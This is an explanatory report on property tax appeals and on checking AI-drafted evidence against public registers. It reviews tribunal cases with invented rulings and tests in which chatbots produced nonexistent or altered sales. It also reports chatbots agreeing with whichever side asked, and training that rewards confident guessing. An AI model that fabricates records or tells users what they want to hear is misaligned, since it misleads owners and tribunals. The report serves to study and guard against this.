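# Checking AI-written evidence against public records in property tax and other administrative appeals

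## How does a property tax appeal work, and what counts as evidence?

Property tax is a yearly charge on land and buildings, and in most places the amount depends on what the property is worth. A public official or agency, the assessor, sets a value for each property, called the assessment. An owner who thinks the assessment is too high can appeal, often without a lawyer, to a tribunal that decides what the property was worth on a particular date. The usual evidence is sales of similar properties, called comparable sales.

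Some owners now have a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prepare their appeals. It can write a fluent appeal in a minute, but it can also include sales that never took place and rulings that no tribunal made. Property appeals are unusual in that governments record who bought what, and often for how much, so a sceptical reader can often look up a sale. Whether anyone does so depends a good deal on how appeals run and who has to prove what.

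### From the assessor's office to the court

British Columbia is a convenient main example because one agency, BC Assessment, values the whole province. Its *Lower Mainland 2026 Property Assessments Announced* reports that it valued 2,233,648 properties for 2026. That is too many to appraise one at a time, so the agency's appraisers analyse recent sales to understand the market and use the results to set all the new assessments, as its *Understanding the assessment process* outlines. In this method, called mass valuation, the agency uses sales to estimate roughly what buyers in an area pay for size, age and location, then applies those prices to every house there, sold or unsold.

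The method can be accurate on average and still misvalue a single house, for instance because the agency doesn't know about a cracked foundation. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's decision in *Cheung v. Assessor of Area #01* (2026), a case about a house in Victoria, includes some figures on the method's accuracy. Across 353 residential sales in that jurisdiction in 2024, the median ratio of assessment to sale price was 97.4%, and the typical gap from that median was about 6%.

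Every assessment estimates a property's value as of a set date, called the valuation date. Under British Columbia's *Assessment Act* (1996), the assessor must estimate market value as of July 1, based on the property's physical condition on October 31, and must complete the assessment roll, the list of all assessments, by December 31. The following year's taxes are based on that roll. A 2026 tax bill therefore reflects the market in July 2025, and a sale from spring 2026 is weak evidence of the assessed property's value on that date. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, homes are still valued as of January 1, 2005, as the Northern Ireland Valuation Tribunal noted in *Michael McCoy and Commissioner of Valuation for Northern Ireland* (2026).

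In British Columbia, an owner who disputes an assessment first talks to an appraiser, who goes through the file, explains the figure and points to similar sales. If they agree there is an error, the agency can correct it without a hearing. Over 98% of owners typically accept their assessment without going further. The rest must file a complaint by January 31, and a local Property Assessment Review Panel hears it before March 16.

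BC Assessment's *PARP complaint (appeal) guide* gives the usual length of these hearings as 30 minutes, including roughly six to ten minutes for the owner to present a case. Owners upload their evidence at least a day ahead, but the panel doesn't look at it until the hearing begins. In *Preparing for your PARP hearing*, the Government of British Columbia asks owners to submit no more than ten documents. The panel does not have to give written reasons.

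An owner who loses before the panel has until April 30 to appeal to the Property Assessment Appeal Board, a province-wide tribunal. The board can reopen the whole question of the property's value and can order the assessment agency to hand over any record it holds. Both the panel and the board can also raise the assessment. For example, the owner of 98.84 vacant acres near Tofino complained about an assessment of $732,000, and the panel raised it to $2.5 million. The owner then argued before the board for $544,000, while the assessor argued for between $6 million and $8.2 million. The board set the value at $2,347,450.

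That case went on to the last stage, a court that reviews only questions of law. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *1180268 B.C. Ltd. v. British Columbia* (2026) lists what counts as an error of law: misapplying the Act or a general legal principle, deciding without any evidence, taking a view of the facts that nobody could reasonably hold, or using a method that is wrong in principle. In May 2026 the court found such errors and sent the Tofino valuation back to the board. But it would not reweigh evidence, so only the panel or the board can properly examine a comparable sale.

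Indiana also handles appeals in stages, but at a different pace. A county board hears the first formal challenge, the Indiana Board of Tax Review hears the case afresh, and the Indiana Tax Court reviews the result. In *Chad Riester v. Monroe County Assessor*, Riester, who owned a house in Bloomington and argued his own case, filed in June 2023 and had a telephone hearing before the state board's judge in August 2024. By comparison, British Columbia's panels must finish within about ten weeks of the start of the month in which complaints are due. The Indiana board's 15-page decision in Riester's case lists every exhibit.

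### Who has to prove what

Many systems presume that the assessment is correct. In Northern Ireland, the law presumes a listed value is correct until someone shows otherwise. The tribunal in *McCoy* therefore left an empty, damp cottage at £50,000, because its owner had not effectively challenged the figure. Indiana has the same presumption, but if the assessment rose by more than 5% over the previous year, the burden of proof shifts to the assessor. If neither side then proves a value, the previous year's figure stands. Riester tried to use this exception after his assessment rose 8.6%, from $646,900 to $702,800. However, the county board had since cut it to $656,700, and the rule uses the latest figure, which was only 1.5% above the previous year's.

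Before a British Columbia panel, the person complaining has the burden of proof. Before the appeal board, neither side has a formal legal burden, but whoever asserts a fact must provide evidence for it. In the Tofino case, the assessor claimed that the land had five or more possible access points without identifying any, and the board faulted the owner for failing to rule them out. The court held that this was one of the board's errors, because the assessor should have supported the claim.

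Some places put the burden of proof on the assessor in certain appeals. San Francisco does so for owner-occupied single-family homes that qualify for the homeowners' exemption, according to the San Francisco Assessment Appeals Board's *Assessment Appeals Board Information Page*.

These tribunals are also less strict than courts about evidence. Courts have detailed rules on second-hand statements and on proving that a document is genuine, while San Francisco's hearings do without the formal rules and require only that evidence be "appropriate and meaningful". British Columbia's *Administrative Tribunals Act* (2004) has its own section on the information tribunals may admit, and it governs both the panel and the board. The informality helps self-represented parties, who argue a case without a lawyer or agent and may have little more than a printout and a table typed at home. It presumably makes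 a table written by a chatbot just as easy to submit.

A party has to get evidence admitted and then persuade the tribunal to believe it. The Government of British Columbia's information sheet for owners, *Evidence and the Burden of Proof*, warns that saying an assessment is too high is not enough, and recommends photographs, maps and documents showing sales on or around July 1. The Illinois Property Tax Appeal Board's *Practice and Procedures* distinguishes a full appraisal from a letter in which an appraiser simply states a value, because the board cannot independently verify a letter that leaves out the data. Riester listed four recordings among his exhibits but supplied only sheets of paper with triangles printed at the bottom, and the judge excluded all four after the assessor objected.

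### Why a list of sales is not enough

Suppose the assessor has valued a home at $520,000 and the owner finds three nearby sales, at $500,000, $510,000 and $540,000. The middle price alone doesn't justify a $10,000 cut, because none of the three houses matches the owner's. An appraiser would adjust each price to estimate what that house would have sold for if it had been like the owner's and had sold on the valuation date.

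| Sale | Price | How it differs from the home under appeal | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $500,000 | Has no garage | +$15,000 | $515,000 |
| B | $540,000 | 150 square feet larger | −$15,000 | $525,000 |
| C | $510,000 | Sold before a 2% market rise | +$10,200 | $520,200 |

The direction of the adjustments is easy to get wrong. Sale A's price goes up because the property lacks a feature the owner's home has, while Sale B's goes down because it has an extra one. The adjusted median is $520,200, which is $200 above the assessment, so the sales no longer support the owner's appeal.

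The result now depends on whether the adjustments, such as $15,000 for a garage and $100 a square foot, can be justified. Appraisers look for support in the market, for example by finding pairs of sales that differ in little except the garage. In *Riester*, neither side did this work.

Riester compared assessments rather than sale prices, using six other properties in his subdivision and twelve in a neighbouring one. For example, lots of 2.58 to 5.38 acres next door had land assessments of $46,300 to $55,300, while lots of 1.04 to 1.37 acres in his own subdivision were assessed at over $100,000. But he did not adjust for differences between the properties, and an assessment is the assessor's valuation, which may differ from what buyers would pay.

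The assessor's consultant used three sales from Riester's own subdivision, all from 2021 because he could find no valid ones from 2022, and added 10% to reflect the change in the county's median price. He then adjusted for differences such as bedrooms, bathrooms, age and condition, and arrived at values between $589,300 and $746,600. He based many of these adjustments on the state's cost schedules, but the cost of installing a bathroom may differ from what a buyer will pay for one. For others he cited "market evidence" that turned out to be methods he had seen appraisers use. The Indiana Board of Tax Review found that neither side had proved a value, so the presumption applied and the value stayed at $656,700.

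The board rejected the consultant's analysis even though the sales were genuine and the state's own sales disclosure forms for all three were in evidence. The Victoria case was similar. The owner, Stephen Cheung, represented himself and put forward five additional sales. They were 2.8 to 13.3 kilometres from his house, much farther than the other comparables, and their prices ranged from $1.95 million to $3.95 million. The appeal board preferred the assessor's analysis, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed his appeal. An AI-drafted case could fail in the same way even if every sale in it were genuine.

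Professionals also get adjustments wrong. In the Tofino case, the assessor wanted to raise the price of a distant sale by 59.6% to account for its inferior location. The board refused because the supporting analysis compared only one example. It did accept the owner's size adjustments and a time adjustment of 2.2% a month that both sides agreed on.

### Where the facts are on record

In this report, a register is an official record of transactions or properties kept by someone other than the filing party. Three kinds matter most here. Deeds, held in a land title office or county recorder's office, show who transferred a property to whom and when. Transfer declarations, such as Indiana's sales disclosures, are forms on which the parties to a sale report its price and circumstances. Assessment rolls and the assessor's record card for each property give assessed values and details such as floor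 area and year built.

In the worked example, a transfer declaration could confirm that Sale A closed at $500,000, and a record card could confirm the missing garage. Confirming the 2% market rise would take an index or a large batch of sales rather than a single entry.

Even a correct sale price doesn't necessarily reflect the market. The sale must also be at arm's length, meaning between unrelated and willing parties. San Francisco's appeals board asks whether the property was on the open market, whether the seller had to sell quickly, and whether buyer and seller knew each other. A deed from a mother to her son can look much like any other deed, which is one reason assessors and appraisers have professional standards for verifying sales.

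In British Columbia, anyone can inspect the assessment roll, and the agency's free online search lets owners compare their assessments with the selling prices of similar properties. To trace people who misuse the data, the Act allows the agency to plant fictitious entries in the public version of the roll, though not in copies it supplies to the appeal board. An owner could therefore in principle copy a non-existent property from an official source without using AI.

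Several US states do not make sale prices public. Texas and Utah, for example, do not require buyers to report the price to a public office. A deed there can prove that a house changed owners in March without showing the price. Owners have to get prices from estate agents, whose listing databases are private, or from whatever data the assessor has collected and is willing to disclose.

### What a language model can get wrong

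A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It drafts an appeal a small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. Tables of comparable sales have a familiar form, with an address, a date, a price and a floor area, and a model can reproduce that form very well even when there is no real sale behind each row. A model "invents" a sale when it produces a specific claim of fact with no source, which doesn't require any intention to deceive. Many current systems can also search the web or read files that the user supplies. This gives them real records to work from, but they can still miscopy a record or choose a poor one.

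Four kinds of error need separate names, because they call for different checks. The three-sale example shows what each could do to an appeal.

| Error | Definition | Example | New median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented record | A cited transaction, document or entry that does not exist | A fictitious sale with an adjusted price of $480,000 replaces Sale B | $515,000 |
| Altered record | A real record with a wrong price, date, size or other detail | The appeal gives Sale B's price as $504,000 instead of $540,000 | $515,000 |
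| Unsuitable record | A real, correctly cited record that does not support the point | A sale between relatives, at an adjusted $450,000, replaces Sale C | $515,000 |
| Invented authority | A ruling, statute or professional standard that does not exist or does not say what the party claims | A fictitious ruling tells tribunals to use unadjusted prices | $510,000 |

A search of the right register should expose an invented record, provided the register is complete and open. It won't expose an altered record, because the sale is in the register. Someone has to compare the details one by one, and where prices are secret, even that may miss a false price. An unsuitable record matches the register exactly, so finding the fault takes knowledge of the parties, the valuation date or the local market. People also file such records without using AI, as Cheung's distant sales show. Land registers are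 no use for checking an invented authority, which requires a database of rulings, the statute book or the text of the professional standard.

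## What AI errors have tribunals and courts found in valuation disputes?

In valuation disputes, tribunals and courts have mostly caught one of the four kinds of error, the invented authority. An owner arguing his own case, a trust's lawyer, a county's lawyer and an elected assessor have all filed invented rulings. In several of these cases, the judge inferred from the kind of mistake that the person had used a language model, but nobody established it. The best-documented example from an owner's appeal comes from British Columbia.

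### Five missing rulings in Vancouver

*Ren v. Area 09* (2025) concerned an 18,312-square-foot lot in Vancouver's Mount Pleasant neighbourhood. Fires in 2023 and 2024 wrecked its apartment building, and the city then enforced a demolition order that left only the foundation of an underground car park. The assessor valued the property at $19,082,000 for 2025. The owner, Fu D. Ren, who represented himself, told the Property Assessment Appeal Board that it was worth about $10 million.

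*Multi-million-dollar Vancouver property owner may have used AI* (Lambie, 2025) describes Ren's two arguments, based on the board's decision. In one, he started with $12 million, the price at which a salesperson had suggested listing the lot, and took off 20% for "market resistance" to get $9.6 million. He quoted three rulings, from the board and the province's courts, to support the discount.

Ren's other argument was that the cost of clearing the site should be deducted from the value of the land. He had five invoices from the city for demolition, security and maintenance, totalling $2,030,287.14, which he hadn't paid. To support the deduction, he quoted two court decisions endorsing what he called the "Demolition and Restoration Method".

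The assessor reported that the three rulings on the discount were not in CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, or on the board's website. The two demolition decisions did not exist either. The chair of the board's panel, John Bridal, added that Ren's references to appraisal standards were incorrect and possibly falsified.

The invented rulings supported a discount that lowered Ren's figure from $12 million to $9.6 million. Even without the discount, the figure would have rested on a suggested asking price rather than a sale, so it wouldn't have shown what any buyer would pay. The invoices covered costs up to March 2025, well past the October 31, 2024 cut-off for the property's physical condition, and Bridal noted that they were not fully detailed. Someone who only looked up the rulings would have missed these weaknesses.

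Bridal could not tell whether the rulings were "hallucinations", meaning material that a language model makes up, or deliberate falsehoods, but he decided that the submission breached the board's code of conduct either way. He also faulted Ren for not disclosing the use of AI, a finding that assumes Ren did use it, and for not correcting the submission once he knew it was wrong. Ren said he had acted in good faith, but he filed no rebuttal.

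Even so, Bridal cut the assessment by 4.9%, to $18,144,000. Ren's arguments almost certainly did not cause the cut, because Bridal found that they gave no reasonable basis for a market value. The board can reopen the whole valuation, so an owner can win a reduction even when their submission does not support one.

In CBC's *AI 'hallucinations' could prove real problem for owner of fire-ravaged Vancouver property* (2025), Bridal complained that both the assessor and the board had needed to investigate, and he thought this might warrant an order for costs. Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*, a 2026 column by the former litigator Tom Macintosh Zheng, reports that the eventual award was $910, the highest costs award among the 28 Canadian decisions he had collected on AI misuse other than fictitious citations.

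### Errors by officials and lawyers

In a Minnesota case, the government side filed the invented rulings, whereas in *Ren* the assessor did the checking. Wright County was in dispute with a company called Delano Crossing 2016 over an assessment, and in February 2025 the county asked the Minnesota Tax Court for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Its brief cited five rulings. According to the court's *Order on Sanctions* (2025), the judges discovered before the hearing that none of them existed, and the county then admitted that AI had drafted much of the brief.

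The lawyer who signed the brief said that she had filed a draft by mistake and had noticed the problem at about 6:48 p.m. the evening before the hearing. The judges did not believe that a better version had ever existed. At the hearing she offered real rulings to replace the invented ones and argued that the county's position was still sound. The judges found that the new rulings didn't support it either. For example, the county had argued that missed deadlines could justify summary judgment against the company, but none of the new rulings was about summary judgment. The argument would therefore have been wrong even if the brief had cited real rulings, though the error would have been harder to notice.

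The court denied the county's motion on its merits and referred the lawyer to the state's professional responsibility board. It imposed no sanction because it considered the episode a sufficient deterrent. It said that if a future motion relied on fake authority, it would generally deny the motion without working through the arguments.

In *Tippecanoe County Assessor v. Craig Goergen*, decided by the Indiana Tax Court in October 2025, the assessor made the error. An elected official who was not a lawyer, he was challenging the Indiana Board of Tax Review's refusal to postpone a case. The court asked whether he could represent his office without a lawyer, and he filed a brief arguing that he could. The brief cited *Hamilton County Assessor v. Allisonville Road Partnership*, with a volume and page number, as a 2021 decision of the Indiana Tax Court, but the court had made no such decision.

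The homeowner on the other side had filed no response, so the judge, Justin McAdam, had to point this out himself. He thought generative AI was the likely source but could not be certain. He admonished the assessor and gave him a month to find a lawyer. He based that order on Indiana's rules about who may appear in court, but used the invented case to illustrate the risks of letting non-lawyers represent others.

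The assessor had made the invention fairly easy to catch by attributing it to the judge's own court. Ren likewise attributed some of the rulings he cited to the board hearing his appeal. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, describes a British example from 2023 in which a taxpayer contesting a penalty cited nine decisions of the tribunal she was addressing. Both the tribunal and the tax authority checked and found that none existed, and the summaries she supplied contained oddities such as American spellings. A tribunal keeps its own decisions and has some idea of what is in them, but it has no comparable knowledge of what a particular house sold for.

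In December 2025, the Oregon Tax Court found a similar error in a family trust's appeal over the loss of its farm-use special assessment, which lowers the taxable value of farmland. The trust's lawyer had cited a precedent that did not exist. The court suggested that generative AI had probably produced it and warned him against using AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trust’s Attorney Warned Against AI Use in Property Tax Appeal* (2025). It declined to sanction the trust, according to Kostro's *Ore. Tax Court Axes Trust's Appeal Of Special Assessment Nix* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Oregon Tax Court Partially Dismisses Taxpayer Farm Use Assessment Appeal* (2025), which appears to describe the same ruling, attributes the loss of the assessment to a failure to meet income requirements. The trust's challenge to that disqualification would have failed even with accurate citations, because the trust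 filed it well after the 90-day deadline.

These three cases show that professionals and officials file invented legal authorities in property tax litigation. None involved an invented sale, so they provide little evidence of how models handle evidence of value. The Indiana ruling concerned who could speak for the assessor's office, and the Oregon dispute was over eligibility for a tax scheme.

### Errors in expert valuations

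Appraisers and other experts deal with that evidence directly. In *Riddle Aggregates LLC v. Commissioner*, a US Tax Court case about an easement, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relied on an appraiser to rebut the other side's evidence. A landowner who permanently gives up the right to develop land can sometimes claim the lost value as a tax deduction, and the landowner and the IRS then argue about what the land was worth.

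Miller & Chevalier's *Katherine Jordan Quoted on AI-Generated Errors in Tax Court Litigation*, a law firm notice, reports that opposing lawyers found AI-related errors, including fabricated citations, in the appraiser's rebuttal reports. The court expressed "grave concerns", and the government decided to withdraw the reports. The notice does not specify whether the citations were to rulings, appraisal literature or data, so the case can't be counted as one of invented sales. Still, the government lost part of its valuation evidence because of the errors, a more serious consequence than a warning.

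An earlier expert went further and had an AI system write a whole valuation report, in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius. The 172-page report valued the company's token, CEL, and the court excluded it as unreliable in November 2023. According to Charlotin's summary, it contained almost no supporting citations, repeated passages of text, gave incorrect trade dates, and credited the token with governance rights that it lacked. Although the case did not involve property, it is the closest of these cases to an altered sale record, because a wrong date for a token trade is much like a wrong date for a house sale.

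*Matter of Weber*, a New York case from October 2024, raised a different problem, because an expert could not explain calculations he had used. A woman managing a trust for her nephew sold a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas for $485,000 in January 2022. The nephew argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert assumed that an early sale would have produced $250,000, and estimated what that sum would have grown to in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund, a mix of shares and bonds. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. At the hearing he couldn't recall what he had typed into it or say which sources it had used or how it reached its answers.

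In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) then asked Copilot, on three of the court's own computers, for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from December 31, 2004 to January 31, 2021. The first computer returned $949,070.97, the second $948,209.63, and the third a little more than $951,000. The first answer also differed from the expert's figure. Schopf accepted that the variations were not large but thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

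The three answers lie within about 0.3% of each other. Rerunning the question showed that the answer was not reproducible, but not which answer was right, if any. Even three identical answers could have been wrong. A better check would have been to calculate the answer from the fund's published prices and distributions, just as someone might look up a sale in a register instead of asking a chatbot about it again.

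Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It replied "You bet" and then recommended a check with experts. He took its answers as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. He may be right, but a chatbot's general remarks about itself are poor evidence about a particular calculation.

The expert's more serious mistakes did not depend on Copilot. He calculated damages from the end of 2004, although the trust did not receive the house until 2008. His supplementary report left out the $485,000 from the actual sale. He assumed closing costs of $20,000, but the closing statement showed $38,070. Schopf rejected the damages calculation for faults like these before addressing the use of AI, and he dismissed all the nephew's objections. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it.

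A Dutch appeal court had faced the missing-prompt problem seven months earlier, in a property tax valuation case. The company's representative used statements from ChatGPT to dispute the capitalisation factor (a multiplier that converts a year's rent into a value) and the discount for the effects of COVID-19. He did not disclose his prompts. According to Charlotin, the court in The Hague gave the statements no weight because nobody could verify them. The entry does not report any invented ruling or sale.

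### Has anyone been caught with invented sales?

In June 2024, the same court considered evidence much closer to a list of comparable sales, but for cars. A company wanted a lower trade-in value for a vehicle to reduce its registration tax, and its lawyer had ChatGPT list ten models "economically comparable" to a Ferrari 812 Superfast. The court required cars that an average consumer would regard as similar, and held that a chatbot's associations between luxury cars could not establish this. In Charlotin's account, the problem was the choice of comparables, not their existence, so these were unsuitable records.

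| Case | Who filed the material | Error | Who caught it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ren*, British Columbia, 2025 | Self-represented owner (AI suspected) | Five invented rulings | Assessor, who could not find them in CanLII or on the board's site | Breach of code; $910 in costs; assessment still cut by 4.9% |
| Delano Crossing, Minnesota, 2025 | County's lawyer | Five invented rulings | Judges, before the hearing | Motion denied; lawyer referred to professional board |
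| Tippecanoe County, Indiana, 2025 | Elected assessor (AI suspected) | One invented ruling | Judge | Admonishment |
| Family trust, Oregon, 2025 | Owner's lawyer (AI suspected) | One invented ruling | Court | Warning; challenge too late |
| *Riddle Aggregates*, US Tax Court | Tax authority's appraiser | Fabricated citations | Opposing lawyers | Government withdrew the reports |
| *Weber*, New York, 2024 | Nephew's expert | Unexplained calculation, outside the four kinds | Judge, after testimony and three reruns | Calculation rejected, largely for other faults |
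| Property valuation, The Hague, March 2024 | Company's representative | Unverifiable statements, outside the four kinds | Court | No weight |
| Car valuation, The Hague, June 2024 | Company's lawyer | Unsuitable comparables | Court | Argument rejected |
| Celsius, New York, 2023 | Valuation expert | Wrong trade dates and other factual errors | Court | Report excluded |

A partial search of Charlotin's database found no decision in which a party cited comparable sales that did not exist. The database, which Vaquill AI (2026) put at 2,184 cases in October, classifies errors partly by what they affect. Most entries concern case law, but an invented sale would presumably fall under "Exhibits or Submissions". The database lists 50 decisions dated between January 9 and 23, 2026. All involve errors about case law, and two also involve exhibits or submissions, but neither of those two entries mentions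 property sales.

Models may invent sales more often than the database shows. A case normally enters it only if a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on made-up material. Someone therefore has to notice the invention and write it down, which British Columbia's review panels don't have to do. A tribunal can also reject sales because they are too far away or lack adjustments, without considering whether they took place.

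Zheng made a related point about tribunals in general, that a busy adjudicator will sometimes decide a case on the arguments that hold up and set the rest aside. Of the 28 decisions in the Slaw column, 20 came from tribunals and 25 involved self-represented parties. Many property appeals are also heard by tribunals and brought by people representing themselves. In some of the 28 decisions, people had used chatbots to produce evidence rather than legal argument. One applicant asked a chatbot how to tell that a horse needs dental work, had it summarise a veterinary clinic's records, and submitted the output as proof.

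Zheng complained that in such cases "there is no CanLII for facts". Claims about house sales are easier to check than claims about horses' teeth, at least where sale prices are public.

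## How often do models invent records when asked to build a case?

No published study seems to have measured how often language models invent sales when an owner asks for help with a property tax appeal. A few lawyers and estate agents have informally tried similar requests, and some of the sales they got back did not exist. In larger tests of general knowledge, some models guessed on 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly, while others guessed on 59%. Access to real sale records probably matters at least as much as the choice of model.

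### Why a model would invent a sale

Suppose a property owner gives a chatbot an address and asks for five nearby sales that show the assessment is too high. If the chatbot has no access to the sales register, it can produce plausible addresses and prices using only what it retained from training. But that probably doesn't include what 14 Elm Street sold for in May 2025, and nobody could work out that price from other facts.

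Zhu and Han (2025), in *REAL*, tested eleven models' knowledge of particular homes with multiple-choice questions about housing developments in Beijing, such as which of four had the most green space. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 45% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. An in-house model from Beike, the property company where Zhu and Han work, got 78%, which they attribute to the company's internal data. The outside models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But a development's green space is likely to be listed in far more places online than the price of a single sale, so models may do worse on sale prices.

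*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests why chatbots answer when they don't know, comparing them to students facing a hard exam. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored, rather than rely on a few specialised tests of hallucination.

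Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which pushes models further towards guessing. A table of five sales with exact prices presumably looks more helpful than a reply that the chatbot has no sales data.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far developers can fix this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. A model can still avoid inventing a sale by declining to answer or looking the sale up. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically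 overconfident. Good judgement on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to an open-ended request for five sales.

The owner in this example also asked a one-sided question. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, so training on their ratings can produce models that go along with the user. In *Adjusting the Temperature*, Smith (2025), chief counsel at the Kansas Department of Revenue, compared the problem to asking a staff appraiser to confirm that a parcel is worth at least $500,000. He called this his biggest issue with using language models.

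The Paperless Agent's *How to Handle a Seller Who Priced Their Home with ChatGPT* repeats a story from the broker Ryan Serhant about a $50 million penthouse in Manhattan. ChatGPT agreed with the buyer, who asked whether the price was too high, and with the seller, who asked whether it was too low. But this anecdote is second-hand, Smith was giving an opinion, and both concern judgements of value. A one-sided request might lead a model to invent sales at low prices, or only to pick the low-priced ones from a genuine list.

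### Tests on real and fictional homes

In Pullman & Comley's *AI In Real Estate Appraisal*, a law firm's property tax team describes the most direct test, an experiment it ran in one afternoon. Three practitioners entered identical prompts into the same AI model at the same moment, then repeated this with other models. The answers differed every time and often drew on different source data. One answer relied on "phantom sales". In another instance, a model changed its answer after the user suggested that the first one was unsatisfactory.

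The lawyers' experiment shows that a model can invent sales when asked about property values, but it does not show how often this happens, because they did not report how many sales they received or how many were invented. They also did not name the models. They called them "open-source", but they used the same label for Copilot, a proprietary Microsoft product. Their post is undated, but it discusses *Matter of Weber*, the October 2024 ruling on an expert's use of Copilot, and a copy of Pullman & Comley's text was online by late April 2025, so the models they used are at least a year and a half old.

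Two newer tests come from an estate agent near Austin, Texas. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Help Me Buy a Home*, Neuhaus (2026) asked ChatGPT for comparable sales for a house he knew was on the market. He checked the six it listed against the multiple listing service, the database local agents share. Three did not exist, two had sold at different prices, and one was roughly accurate. ChatGPT also wrote that the asking price of $525,000 was too high because similar homes had sold for $445,000 to $475,000. The recent sales he considered relevant were at $515,000, $530,000 and $545,000.

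Neuhaus (2026) reported a day later, in *ChatGPT Told Me My House Was Worth $X*, that he had asked ChatGPT to value a different house and then to list the sales behind its valuation. It gave him three. One was unsuitable because it was from 2022, and another because it was in a different neighbourhood. He could not find the third in either the listing database or the parcel records.

Across the two tests, four of the nine sales were apparently invented, two were altered, two were unsuitable and one was usable. Four out of nine is 44%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Even that range assumes nine independent draws, but the sales came from two conversations about houses that Neuhaus picked himself.

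Neuhaus's results also call for caution because he built a tool that connects chatbots to listing data, so he has an interest in showing that they do badly without it. He did not say which version of ChatGPT he used or whether it searched the web. He used "did not exist" loosely. When he asked ChatGPT for homes currently for sale, he wrote that none of the five it listed existed, but one was a property that had sold in 2019. A listing database can also miss a real sale if the owner sold privately.

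Both of his tests produced values that were too low, which would help an owner in an appeal. The owner would therefore have less reason to check the figure than a buyer who might lose a house by underbidding.

In August 2026, The Paperless Agent, a real estate marketing firm, gave ChatGPT only an address and got a value of $1 million to $1.05 million, higher than the $823,000 to $940,000 from the firm's own analysis. ChatGPT included a table of comparable sales, with no sign that one record had been altered. When the firm asked for the closing dates, ChatGPT corrected that entry, changing a "closed sale" at $975,000 to a list price from May 1. It attributed the mistake to Texas being a state that doesn't publish sale prices.

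Zhu and Han ran a much larger test of a related problem, whether models point out that a place doesn't exist. Some of their 1,014 questions about Beijing homes mentioned made-up developments, districts, roads or local facilities. In one, they asked for an analysis of "Poly Yujing Residence", a development they had invented. The models tended to describe such places instead of questioning them. They hallucinated in 61% to 93% of answers to questions with a fictional name, and in under 6% of answers to those with only real names. Another model, GPT-4, marked the answers, and human annotators agreed with it on at least 95% of the answers they checked from each of five models.

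Greater knowledge of real developments did not clearly reduce hallucination. The second version of Beike's in-house model scored 78% on questions about real developments, up from 65% for the first version, but it hallucinated about fictional places 69% of the time, up from 61%.

These figures suggest that if an invented address gets into a draft, an owner who tries to check it by asking a chatbot to describe the property may get a description even though the property doesn't exist. They are not rates of invented sales, because the user supplied the false name and the models are now old.

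### How often models guess

For current models, the most useful figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. The test covers fields such as business, law and health. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. It measures whether a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, though it isn't a test of property sales.

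Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all its responses that were wrong, partly right or not attempted. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high levels of reasoning effort, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The lowest rate is 4%, which Gemini 4 Carbon reaches at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

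The guessing rate applies only to the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model with a 59% rate answers half the questions correctly, wrong guesses make up 59% of the other half, or 29.5% of all its answers. The table shows how much this share depends on accuracy. The accuracy figures are illustrations, not the scores of the models with those guessing rates.

| Questions answered correctly | Wrong guesses at a 4% rate | Wrong guesses at a 59% rate |
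| --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 0.8% of all answers | 12.4% of all answers |
| 50% | 2.0% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 53.1% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. A model without access to a register would probably be far less accurate about the prices of ordinary houses, so the bottom row may be the closest to an owner's situation. That assumes the model guesses as readily about house sales as about the test's questions. It might guess less often if it was trained to refer people to local records, or more often because a request for a list of five sales calls for five answers.

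A low guessing rate doesn't mean a model can answer many questions, either. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, very few by current standards. A model can score well on this measure even if it can answer few questions, as long as it declines most of the rest. For an appeal, though, a refusal is much safer than a guess, because the owner then knows to look elsewhere.

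The rates also change quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on difficult questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, so developers can evidently reduce guessing. The firm reported a higher rate, 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it had removed the easiest questions from the test in October, so the two Astra figures are hard to compare. A result for "ChatGPT" from one month may not hold for the version an owner uses the next.

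### When the model can look things up

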